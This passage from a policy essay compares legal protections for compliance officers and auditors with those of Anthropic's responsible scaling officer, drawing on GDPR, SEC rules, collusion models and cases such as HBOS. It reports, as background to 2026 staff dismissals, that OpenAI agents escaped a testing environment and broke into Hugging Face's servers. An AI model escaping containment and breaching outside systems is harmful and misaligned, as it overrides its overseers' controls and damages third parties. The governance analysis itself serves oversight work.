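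An employer can get around a ban on dismissing someone "for performing" their tasks by giving another reason. In the case behind the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), a German company had appointed its head of legal affairs as data protection officer in February 2018. It dismissed her that July, saying that it was outsourcing both jobs. German law makes this harder by letting a company dismiss such an officer only for just cause, meaning a reason serious enough to justify ending a contract without notice. The protection lasts for a year after the officer leaves the post. The German courts held that a reorganisation was not just cause.

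The company argued that Germany had gone further than EU law allowed. The CJEU disagreed, ruling that member states may protect data protection officers more strongly than the GDPR does, as long as employers can still remove an officer who is unqualified or doesn't do the work. The stronger protection is much better for a witness, who does not have to prove the employer's motive.

Strong protection can also keep an officer with a conflict of interest in the job. The CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) concerned a data protection officer who also chaired the works council, the body that represents a German company's employees. X-FAB removed him from the data protection role at the state regulator's request. The court again accepted Germany's just-cause rule, but added that the rule must not protect an officer whose other duties create a conflict of interest. Such a conflict may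 exist if those duties lead the officer to decide why and how the organisation processes personal data, because the officer must review those decisions independently. The court left the decision to the German judges, who ruled later in 2023 that the two roles were incompatible.

By this standard Anthropic's RSO, who approves releases and by default investigates complaints about them, has a conflict of interest, though the GDPR doesn't govern the RSO. Regulators do enforce the standard where it applies. In 2022 Berlin's data protection authority announced a fine of €525,000 against an online retail company whose data protection officer was supposed to check decisions he had made as the manager of two firms processing its data.

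### Access to data

Article 38 also requires the organisation to give its data protection officer the necessary resources and "access to personal data and processing operations" (*Article 38 Position of the data protection officer*). This is about the closest any of these rules comes to a legal right to enter compartments, though it covers only what the officer needs for data protection.

American compliance officers generally have no such right, but the Justice Department gives companies a reason to grant one. When prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, they consider how good its compliance programme was at the time of the offence and how good it is now. The department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions for them to ask, including whether compliance staff can get the relevant data in time to monitor what the company does, whether anything blocks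 their access, and whether they know which data sources exist. A register of compartments would show compliance staff at an AI lab which sources exist.

Other questions concern the compliance department's standing. An earlier edition of the Justice Department's *Evaluation* told prosecutors to compare compliance with other departments in pay, rank, resources and access to decision-makers, and to ask about staff turnover. The 2024 edition added a comparison between the resources a company uses to find business opportunities and those it uses to manage risk. A developer whose engineers direct thousands of AI agents while its compliance team works from a spreadsheet would do badly on that comparison. The software company Diligent (2022) highlighted a question about whether a company's periodic review is a "snapshot" or relies on continuous access to operational data across the business. Gomez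 and colleagues found that a yearly snapshot could miss several model releases.

On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced additional guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use AI (which the department now calls "Super Intelligence"). According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), prosecutors will ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people told an AI system and what the system did. They may also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems. If the company chose a service that keeps no prompts or outputs, prosecutors will consider whether that choice was reasonable.

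This partly answers Forethought's worry that companies will avoid keeping logs in case a court demands them, since missing logs could now count against a company too. The same records would help a designated witness, who is also an obvious candidate for the independent person doing the reconstruction.

Still, the guidance puts little pressure on companies. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that it creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular compliance structure. The department also said that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI. Its prosecutors ask these questions only once they suspect a federal crime. Breaking a voluntary safety promise usually isn't one, though it might be if the company used the promise to deceive investors or customers.

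Companies may also doubt that prosecutors will bring cases at all. The campaign group Public Citizen counted 205 corporate enforcement cases that the Trump administration had dropped or reversed by late October 2026 (Jaeger, 2026, *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases*). That same week, Tysen Duva, the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told a conference that boards and executives must approve ample resources for compliance (Appel, 2026, *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*). If a compliance officer quotes Duva at a budget meeting, a sceptical finance director can cite Public Citizen's count in response.

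### A personal signature

Some compliance officers must sign statements that the authorities can hold against them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates much of the American derivatives market, requires a swap dealer's CCO to prepare an annual report on how well the firm's compliance policies work. The report must list material breaches and what the firm did about them. The CCO or the chief executive then certifies, under penalty of law, that to the best of their knowledge and reasonable belief the report is accurate and complete in all material respects. The SEC has a similar rule for dealers in security-based swaps, under which a dealer that finds material errors or omissions must "promptly submit an amended compliance report".

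Much of the benefit of requiring a compliance officer's signature comes before the officer signs, because the requirement gives them a reason to ask for evidence. Colleagues understand a request like "I can't certify this until I've seen the logs" and don't have to take it as an accusation. But the CFTC's wording covers only what the signer knows and reasonably believes, so an officer who has never heard of a secret project, and had no reason to suspect one, can truthfully certify a report that leaves it out.

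EU medicines law requires a signature at a more useful time, because a manufacturer may not release a batch of medicine until a "qualified person" has certified that the company made and tested it properly. The law sets the training and experience this person needs, and the authorities can suspend them for neglecting the job. Under a similar rule for AI models, the programmers in the March example couldn't have started work on March 3, because nobody could have certified a test that didn't finish until March 10.

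OpenAI's new review before a model moves from research to staff use somewhat resembles a qualified person's certification of a drug batch, but without the personal legal duty. The comparison is limited because experts disagree about which tests would establish that a model is safe, whereas a batch of tablets either contains the right dose or doesn't. A qualified person at an AI company could certify that the company ran the tests it promised, but would have much less basis for certifying that the model is safe.

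### When officers report to the authorities

Most of the protections so far help an officer who reports inside the company, but banks must sometimes report outside it. When an American bank suspects that a transaction involves money laundering or certain other crimes, it must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. It generally has 30 days after spotting the problem, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. Staff may not tell the subject of the report that it exists, and the law protects the bank and its employees from civil lawsuits over it.

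A duty to report is easier on the officer than a right to report, because colleagues can't reasonably call a required report disloyal. The duty applies as soon as the officer suspects wrongdoing, so the officer doesn't need proof. Banks must also tell their directors about these reports. If the suspect is a director or senior executive, the bank tells the other directors but not the suspect.

But these reports mostly concern a bank's customers, so the officer seldom accuses the boss. Banks also have good reason to file when in doubt, because regulators punish missing reports more readily than useless ones. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in its 2023 financial year. An AI regulator would want a much narrower duty, such as reporting any suspicion that a model was used before the developer had finished a required test.

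The GDPR binds data protection officers to secrecy, but it also makes it part of their regular job to cooperate with the data protection authority and act as its contact point. The regulator can therefore question someone inside the company who isn't free to ignore it.

The SEC's whistleblower programme gives most compliance staff little financial incentive to report misconduct. It awards between 10% and 30% of the money collected to people whose information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Compliance and internal audit staff who learned the information through their work can still report it, but they are generally ineligible for an award. Otherwise, an officer could earn a large award by letting a problem grow and then reporting it to the SEC instead of fixing it.

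They can also receive an award if they reasonably believe that a report is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. Otherwise, they qualify once 120 days have passed since they reported the problem internally or learned that the responsible people already knew about it. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties who had reported a problem internally and then gone to the SEC after the company failed to act within 120 days.

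The 120-day rule gives the company a fair chance to respond and gives the officer a date after which waiting is no longer expected. But 120 days would be too long for an AI developer. If an officer reported the March breach internally on March 12, the period would end on July 10, and the company could have released another model by then. A rule for AI might set the deadline at 30 days or the next release, whichever came first.

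### Personal liability

Regulators can also punish compliance officers for doing the job badly. Thomas Haider was the chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a money transfer company, until 2008. While he held the job, swindlers persuaded thousands of people to send them money through MoneyGram, often by pretending to be a relative in trouble or promising a lottery prize. Some of the company's agents took part in the frauds. MoneyGram admitted to criminal failures in 2012 and agreed to forfeit $100 million.

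FinCEN personally fined Haider $1 million in 2014, and the government sued to collect it. One of the accusations resembles the March example. MoneyGram's fraud department knew which outlets had attracted many complaints, but the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally didn't receive that information. The government held Haider responsible for setting up the programme this way and for failing to cut off outlets that were clearly involved in fraud.

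Haider argued that the relevant law allowed penalties only against companies. A federal judge rejected that argument in January 2016. Haider settled in May 2017, accepting responsibility for several failures, paying $250,000 and agreeing not to work in compliance for any money transmitter for three years.

Many compliance officers have a serious objection to this kind of case. An officer rarely commits the underlying offence and often lacks the power to stop it. If officers can lose their savings and career over a mistake, good candidates may choose other work, and those who remain may define their duties as narrowly as possible. Daniel Gallagher, then an SEC commissioner, made a similar argument in 2015 when he voted against two settlements with compliance officers. He feared that such cases would discourage officers from taking ownership of their firms' compliance policies, in case the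 SEC later blamed them for the results.

Andrew Ceresney, the SEC's head of enforcement at the time, said later that year that the agency generally charged compliance officers only when they had taken part in the misconduct, misled regulators, or failed wholesale to carry out their responsibilities. By his account, an honest officer who made a difficult judgement had little to fear. Liability also gives officers a reason they can cite to a chief executive who wants them to look away. Ceresney's reassurance is limited, though, because "wholesale failure" is a matter of judgement, and an officer has to guess in advance how a regulator will use the phrase. I know of no good evidence on how many able people the risk of liability deters.

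Compliance officers at AI companies should probably be given access across compartments before they are made liable. Haider could have arranged for the two departments to share information, but an officer can't do that if a team can refuse them access to its compartment. Punishing that officer for what they failed to see would mostly discourage people from taking the job.

### Whether standing makes a difference

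The best-known evidence that an internal overseer's standing matters comes from banking. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied 72 large, publicly listed American bank holding companies and built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. The index covered whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the experience and activity of the board committee that oversaw risk.

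Companies that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. They also had lower "tail risk", which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by how far a company's shares fell on its worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, companies with higher scores in one year tended to have lower tail risk and higher returns on assets the next.

This doesn't establish that powerful risk officers made the banks safer. Suppose a cautious chief executive takes over, promotes the risk officer and sells the riskiest loans. The bank's score rises and its losses fall, but the chief executive caused both. Ellul and Yerramilli compared banks with themselves over time, which helps account for differences that never change, such as long-standing culture, but is less help when a new chief executive makes both changes at once. The study also covered risk officers rather than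 compliance officers, and measured financial losses rather than broken promises.

Other research is mixed. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks did better in the financial crisis when the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive. That fits the reasoning behind Rule 38a-1, but banks choose their reporting lines too, so the same doubt applies.

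In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new and risky derivatives. They suggested that managers watched their own behaviour less closely once somebody else was responsible for risk. Many of the new risk officers also saw their job as increasing returns for a given level of risk, which made them friendlier to derivatives than regulators had hoped.

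The two main studies conflict less than they seem to. Pernell and colleagues studied what happened when a bank created the post of risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power the officer had. A risk officer with little power could reassure colleagues without restraining them. If so, an AI developer that appoints a designated witness without these protections might be less careful than if it had appointed nobody.

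### The protections and the RSO's published terms

The table compares the strongest rule for each protection with what Anthropic has published about its RSO.

| Protection | Example from a regulated industry | Published terms for the RSO |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and pay | A fund's board approves both, with a majority of independent directors (SEC Rule 38a-1) | Not stated |
| Removal | Only the fund's board can remove the CCO (SEC Rule 38a-1) | Not stated |
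| Undue influence | Ban on coercing, manipulating or misleading the CCO (SEC Rule 38a-1) | No equivalent |
| Reporting to directors | Annual written report and a private meeting with independent directors (SEC Rule 38a-1) | The company updates the board quarterly on noncompliance reports, with no private meeting promised |
| Dismissal for doing the job | Forbidden by GDPR Article 38, with just cause required in Germany | No promise in Anthropic's policies, though California's whistleblower law very likely applies |
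| Conflicting duties | The officer may not decide what they must later review (GDPR Article 38) | The RSO approves releases and by default investigates reports about them |
| Access to data | Access to personal data and processing operations (GDPR Article 38) | No stated right to enter every compartment |
| Personal signature | Certification under penalty of law (CFTC annual report) | The RSO and the chief executive approve each Risk Report, with no such certification |
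| Outside reporting | Duty to report suspected crimes to the Treasury (American banks) | No duty on the RSO to report outside the company |
| Personal liability | Civil penalties for officers responsible for serious failures (the Haider case) | None specific to the post |

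## How designated witnesses are captured or pressured, and what resists it

An officer with full access and legal protection can still keep quiet. Managers can reward silence, which tends to produce capture, or threaten to take something away. Economists have calculated how large a reward must be to outweigh a bribe, and a large experiment in India has tested some remedies. Bankers, auditors and AI researchers have also described what happened when they or their colleagues displeased an employer.

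### Tirole's model of a bribed supervisor

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes an organisation with three parties. A principal owns the organisation or is otherwise affected by what it does, but lacks the time or knowledge to watch the work. An agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. At an AI developer, the principal could be the board or the public, the agent a product team, and the supervisor a designated witness.

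The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the agent wants to hide. In Tirole's version, the proof shows that the agent had an easy job and is passing off a little effort as a lot. The supervisor can't forge evidence but can hide it and claim to have found nothing. Because an honest supervisor also sometimes finds nothing, the principal can't tell whether the claim is true. The agent can therefore pay the supervisor to stay silent, and both gain at the principal's expense.

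Tirole's answer is for the principal to offer the supervisor more for reporting than the agent can offer for silence. Later versions of the model account for the cost of paying someone secretly. In these versions, the supervisor reports honestly if R > k × S, where R is the reward, S is what the agent would lose from a report, and k is the share of each dollar that reaches the supervisor in a usable form.

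Suppose a head of product would lose a $2 million bonus if an officer reported that a model had been released without a promised test. Suppose also that half of any secret payment is lost before it reaches the officer. The officer could then receive at most $1 million for staying silent, so the reward for reporting must be higher than that. A penalty for concealment lowers the reward needed. If there is a 20% chance that the concealment is discovered and costs the officer $3 million, the expected loss is $600,000, and a reward just above $400,000 is enough. But if the company would retaliate, and reporting would therefore cost the officer $1.5 million in future earnings, the reward has to exceed $1.9 million, so protecting the officer from retaliation saves the company $1.5 million.

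Adding a second officer can also reduce the reward the company needs to offer to prevent a bribe. Leaving aside the penalty and the retaliation, suppose two officers have the same evidence and the company offers $600,000 to whichever of them reports first. If they can't coordinate, the head of product has to bribe each of them separately, and each wants at least the $600,000 they could earn by reporting. Delivering $1.2 million costs the head of product $2.4 million, which is more than the bonus is worth. An offer of $600,000 therefore prevents the bribe, whereas with a single officer the company would have had to offer more than $1 million.

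If the officers can coordinate, they can bargain together. A report would earn them only $600,000 in total, so the head of product can spend $1.4 million to get $700,000 to them and still come out ahead. Each officer would get $350,000, but either could get $600,000 by breaking the agreement and reporting first, so it lasts only if they trust each other or can punish a betrayal. Two officers who share an office and a boss are more likely to keep such an agreement than two who have never met.

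A company probably shouldn't follow the model literally and pay its officer for every breach reported. It is safer to reduce what the officer can gain by staying silent. Tirole assumed that the supervisor can't invent evidence, but much of the evidence about AI safety is open to interpretation. An officer who earned $1 million per breach would have a strong reason to interpret ambiguous cases as breaches, and nobody would believe the reports.

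### Promotion, shares, friendship and not looking

Cash bribes are rare and usually illegal. A promotion is easier to arrange, and one of the model's limits does not apply to it, because the manager who offers it spends the company's money. Suppose a promotion is worth $1.6 million to the officer over four years. The head of product could not have delivered that much from a $2 million bonus, but can recommend the officer for a better job at no personal cost. Nobody needs to propose a deal either, because the officer can see which colleagues get promoted.

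An officer who owns company stock may stay quiet to protect its value, even if no one offers them anything. An officer with $10 million of stock loses $500,000 if a report lowers the price by 5%.

Friendship is harder to deal with, because a company can't ban it or find it in the accounts. An officer who has worked beside the product team for years would be reporting friends. The officer may also have come to see things as the team does and believe that the late test didn't matter. A bigger reward doesn't help in that case, because the officer doesn't think they are hiding any evidence.

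The officer can also avoid finding the evidence. An officer who never asked for the evaluation log can truthfully say that they know of no breach. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts payment to stop monitoring. It shows that the principal can ignore this danger if monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost. At a company with many compartments, monitoring is often slow and expensive, so the danger is harder to dismiss.

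### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) called this system "largely corrupted". Auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulates, but the real proportion was 59%.

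Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, covering 473 plants. They changed how audits worked at a randomly chosen half of the plants. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, so an auditor couldn't win business by being lenient. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on how well their readings matched the engineers'.

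Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited also cut their emissions modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Because the plants were chosen at random, differences in their managers' honesty are unlikely to explain these results. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. The regulator could also close plants, and more honest reports might have achieved less without that power.

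An AI developer could easily copy some of this. If it had several officers, it could draw lots to decide who checks which team, and change the assignments without warning. Central payment is harder for one company to arrange, because a pool it funds alone is still its own money. Several developers could pay into a common fund, or a regulator could charge them a levy.

Re-checks are also practical. Suppose an officer clears 100 decisions a year and conceals a breach in five of them. If a second reviewer repeats ten of the checks, chosen at random, there is a 42% chance of catching at least one concealment. That is a considerable risk for someone whose career depends on being believed. But some decisions at an AI company are harder to re-check than emissions in Gujarat, which engineers could measure by putting a probe in a chimney. A reviewer can compare dates or run a test again, but can't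 measure whether a risk was "sufficiently minimized", so an officer who wanted to be lenient would do so in judgement calls like that one.

### How often managers tell auditors to change a finding

Internal auditors are salaried and don't compete for clients, but their superiors can still pressure them. Larry Rittenberg of the University of Wisconsin and Patricia Miller of the accounting firm Deloitte studied this pressure for the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main association. They surveyed North American chief audit executives, receiving 494 responses according to the Journal of Accountancy, and also held interviews and focus groups.

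Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* reports that 54.7% of survey respondents said they had been directed at least once to omit or modify an important finding. About 49% said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area, which is a version of the deal in Bac and Kucuksenel's model and may matter more for a designated witness. And 31.5% said they had been sent to a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone else. Threats ranged from dismissal and even violence to cuts in the audit department's staff and budget.

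The figure was lower in a survey of more than 14,500 audit professionals in 166 countries. CFO reported that 23% said they had been directed to suppress or significantly change a finding they believed was valid, and another 11% preferred not to answer. Rittenberg added the two figures to get a "pressure score" of 34%, which is too high if some people declined to answer because they disliked the question. The gap between the surveys may reflect seniority, since chief audit executives handle the findings that embarrass powerful people.

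The source of pressure to suppress findings depended on rank. *Are internal auditors under pressure to suppress findings?*, a summary by the recruitment firm Barclay Simpson, reports that chief audit executives most often named the chief executive (38%), while 44% of ordinary audit staff said the pressure came from their own department. A rule that protects the head of compliance from the chief executive therefore does little for a junior analyst whose draft report the head of compliance wants to soften.

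People who had faced pressure may have been more willing to respond to these surveys, which count a single incident in a long career as much as a constant problem. The percentages also cover managers' attempts to pressure auditors, without showing how often auditors gave in.

That last limit affects *Internal audit quality and resistance to pressure*, which used the worldwide data and found that resistance was associated with experience, certification, training and objectivity. The study measured resistance by whether anyone had directed the auditor to change a valid finding. Managers may be less inclined to try this with experienced auditors, which would be useful to know when choosing a witness. But the result doesn't establish that experienced auditors refuse more often when directed.

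### Paul Moore at HBOS

From 2002, Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks. He was responsible for overseeing its executives' compliance with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the country's financial regulator. The FSA had personally approved him for two posts that every bank had to fill, covering compliance and money laundering. Despite this formal standing, he reported to the chief financial officer, Mike Ellis, as he explained in *Paul Moore's memo in full* (2009), so his boss was one of the executives he oversaw.

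Moore says he warned that the bank was "going too fast" and that its aggressive selling and lending endangered its customers and financial stability. He presented his findings to the audit committee and the board. According to the journalist Ian Fraser, Moore maintains that the chief executive, James Crosby, then personally fired him in November 2004.

Crosby denied to a parliamentary commission that the bank had removed Moore "because he was a source of challenge", Herald Scotland reported. Lord Stevenson, the former chairman, supported Crosby's account. Crosby seems to have presented the departure as a redundancy. Moore replied that a bank couldn't make redundant a job that the regulator required.

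After investigating, the accountancy firm KPMG reported in April 2005 that it had found no evidence that HBOS had removed Moore for being "excessively robust in the discharge of his functions". Crosby called the report "completely independent". Moore objected, telling the Sunday Herald that KPMG was also the bank's auditor and so had a large client to keep. He had been a KPMG partner until 2002, so the firm had links to both sides. It isn't clear who ordered the investigation. Herald Scotland reported that HBOS had, while *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower* named the FSA.

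HBOS needed a government rescue in October 2008, and Lloyds TSB then took it over. Moore's accusations became public in February 2009. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the FSA, resigned from the regulator.

The collapse made Moore look right about the risks, but it doesn't show why Crosby removed him. A chief executive might have good reasons to remove an officer whose warnings later prove correct. But other evidence supports Moore's view that his department had little power. The FSA had known about weaknesses in the bank's risk management since late 2002, and the accountancy firm PwC had confirmed them. In December 2004, a month after Moore says he lost his job, the FSA found that the risk department still lacked the necessary influence over the business, according to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*.

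Moore had access to the directors, but his boss belonged to the group he was criticising, and the directors weren't willing to back him against the chief executive. Under a rule like the one for American funds, where only the board can remove the compliance officer, Crosby would have had to persuade the directors before removing Moore, though he might have succeeded because the chairman was on his side.

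### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

OpenAI faced a similar dispute after it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute grew out of an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in the nonprofit evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

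The firings were public by October 2, when Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". According to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't describe the violations further.

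The three researchers disputed their dismissals in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote separately that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the company fired the three for putting safety before its near-term interests. Dent (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that the researchers also feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

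Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule while trying in good faith to inform an evaluator, and the company may have enforced the rule more strictly because it disliked the result. Outsiders can't judge, because what the researchers shared and what the rule allowed are confidential, and a company's announcement looks much the same whether a leak is the real reason for a dismissal or an excuse.

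None of the three was a designated witness, and the law may protect them less than one would hope. California protects safety staff who report to a superior or to certain public authorities, but METR is neither. So an employee who has to decide what an outside evaluator may see takes a personal risk with each document, unless the company has stated in writing what staff may share.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, he resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. A resignation is weaker evidence of pressure than a dismissal, since people leave for many reasons. But in either case the company loses someone who knew how the safety reports were written, and the successor has to learn which questions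 to ask.

### A founder with $20 billion in shares

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's RSO, is much harder to dismiss than Moore was. He and his six co-founders each own between 231 million and 244 million shares, according to *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which made each co-founder's stake worth about $20 billion, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (CBS News, 2026).

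At that price, a 1% fall in the shares costs each co-founder about $200 million. No reward for honest reporting could match that. All seven have pledged 80% of their stock to philanthropy, which reduces their personal loss. But the pledges aren't legally binding, and most donors would also mind losing money meant for charity.

Owning shares can make a person more honest as well as less. Suppose that disclosing a breach now would lower the share price by 1%, and that the same breach would lower it by 10% if it came out later. An owner who plans to keep the shares does better by disclosing now if the chance of later discovery is above 10%. Compartments weaken this incentive. If only two people could put the evidence together, the chance of discovery may be well below 10%, and the owner then does better by staying silent, even though the company most needs a witness in such cases.

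McCandlish has another conflict. In 2025 Anthropic made him its Chief Architect and announced that he would continue to lead pretraining, the long first stage of training a model. If he still does, he also runs some of the work that noncompliance reports may be about.

The best reply is that a founder has authority an outsider lacks. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its filing for the share sale, describes a company the founders set up for themselves. That company holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and Gerut reports that each founder has one vote in it. By the regulator's own account, Moore's department lacked influence.

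A founder is also difficult to threaten, so if McCandlish stayed silent, the reason would probably not be fear for his job. Anthropic gave its chief executive and its president about 2.9 million restricted shares each in 2026, which they receive in instalments while they stay, and Gerut infers that the other founders got the same. At the offer price, a founder who left before receiving any of these shares would lose about $240 million, which is only about 1.2% of the founder's stake.

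The power to stop a release should belong to someone the rest of the company will obey, and a founder may be the right person. But the person who investigates whether the company broke its promise shouldn't lose $200 million by finding that it did. Anthropic could leave McCandlish in charge of decisions and appoint a salaried investigator without shares, whose requests every team would have to answer as if they came from McCandlish.

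The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which generally chooses most of the board, could protect such an investigator. That protection would be limited because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Many of those employees presumably own shares too.

### What each remedy would block

The usual proposals for protecting an officer each deal with a particular pressure. None deals with all of them.

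| Remedy | Pressure it blocks | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Dismissal, or the threat of it, after an unwelcome report | Offer a renewal or a better job at the end |
| Removal only by the board | Dismissal by an executive whom the officer has criticised | Persuade the directors, or make the job unbearable |
| Pay from outside the company | Bonuses and shares that lose value when the officer reports | Offer a well-paid job later |
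| Rotation | Friendship and a shared outlook | Wait for an inexperienced successor |
| Several officers | Bribing or frightening one person | Put them under one boss, so that they act as one |
| Automatic outside notice of dismissal | Quiet removal under a pretext | Give a false reason that the recipient can't check |

A fixed term needs to be non-renewable, because an officer who hopes for a second term has a reason to please people near the end of the first. The company should be able to end the term early only for stated causes such as serious misconduct. A rule that only the board can remove the officer is also worth adding because it is easy to adopt, but the HBOS case suggests that it works only if directors don't automatically believe the chief executive. At Anthropic, the directors chosen by the trustees would be the natural people to decide on removal.

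Long terms give officers time to form friendships with the people they check, which rotation is meant to prevent. But an officer who moved on every two years would see only six or seven major releases at the pace Gomez and colleagues estimated, and would leave at about the time they had learned where to look. Drawing lots for which teams each officer checks, as in Gujarat, avoids much of this conflict, because officers keep their knowledge of the company but don't spend years with the same colleagues.

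Pay is the hardest pressure to remove completely, because an outside funder may have its own interests. An industry fund, for example, might prefer officers who don't embarrass its members. A company can still take the most important step alone, which is to pay its officer a fixed cash salary, with no shares and no bonus tied to releases. It could also promise not to promote the officer into the teams they checked for two years after the term ends. The salary would have to be high to attract good candidates, whose colleagues may be making a lot of money from stock, but it would be small compared with what the company spends on training a single model.

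Having several officers as witnesses helps only if they can't easily collude. The board could appoint one and the trustees another, each with the right to report separately. A company may need more than two, but even two would make a private arrangement with either of them much riskier.

An automatic notice would have been useful in the OpenAI dispute. The company would have had to tell an outside body within five days whenever a designated witness was dismissed, resigned, moved to another job or lost access to records. That body would hear from both the witness and the company, and could examine the disputed documents in confidence. It could then say publicly, without revealing any secrets, whether the evidence supported the company's stated reason. This would also protect a company that had dismissed someone for a real leak.

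The recipient has to be willing to act, though. The FSA already knew about the weaknesses at HBOS, yet the public learned of Moore's accusations only after the bank had failed. The recipient should therefore have to publish a short finding within a fixed time of receiving a notice, even if the finding is only that the evidence was inconclusive.

None of these remedies prevents an executive from telling the officer not to look at something, as happened to almost half the chief audit executives in Rittenberg and Miller's survey. They also don't stop the company from cutting the officer's budget until a thorough check is impossible. So the officer has to be the one who chooses what to examine, and the board has to approve the money for it a year in advance.

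## Outside evaluators with employee-like access

Even if a company adopted every protection in the last section and its officer was honest, it might still fail to convince a rival, because the rival knows only that the company pays the officer's salary. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different kind of witness, a team from an outside body that works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic soon had such a team from the nonprofit METR. In November OpenAI agreed to four narrower arrangements.

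### Why a rival discounts the company's own officer

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer is breaking a promise to limit its training runs. The developer's compliance officer then reports no breach. The rival would expect this report 95% of the time if the developer were keeping its promise, and 80% of the time if the developer were breaking it, because the officer might be pressured or might not know. By Bayes' rule, the report lowers the rival's estimate of the chance of a breach only from 30% to 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95), or about 27%, even if the officer is in fact honest.

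Suppose the report comes from an outside evaluator, and the rival thinks such an evaluator would clear a promise-breaking developer only 20% of the time. The same calculation gives about 8%, which might be low enough for the rival to keep its side of a bargain.

If the officer reported a breach, the rival would probably believe it, because the company gains nothing by inventing one. But an agreement between rivals depends mostly on reports of compliance, which are harder to believe.

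An evaluator that works at several developers also has more reason to be honest, because it could lose the trust of them all if one caught it covering for another. OpenAI has also seen how METR handles OpenAI's own records, so it has some basis for judging METR's work at Anthropic. Still, the 20% in the example is invented, and the real figure depends on what the evaluator may see, what it may publish and whether it fears losing its access.

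### Amodei's proposal and the White House accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He came to this view because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei called the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down.

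The evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the company's training process as well as its finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately and called on governments to require it of other developers.

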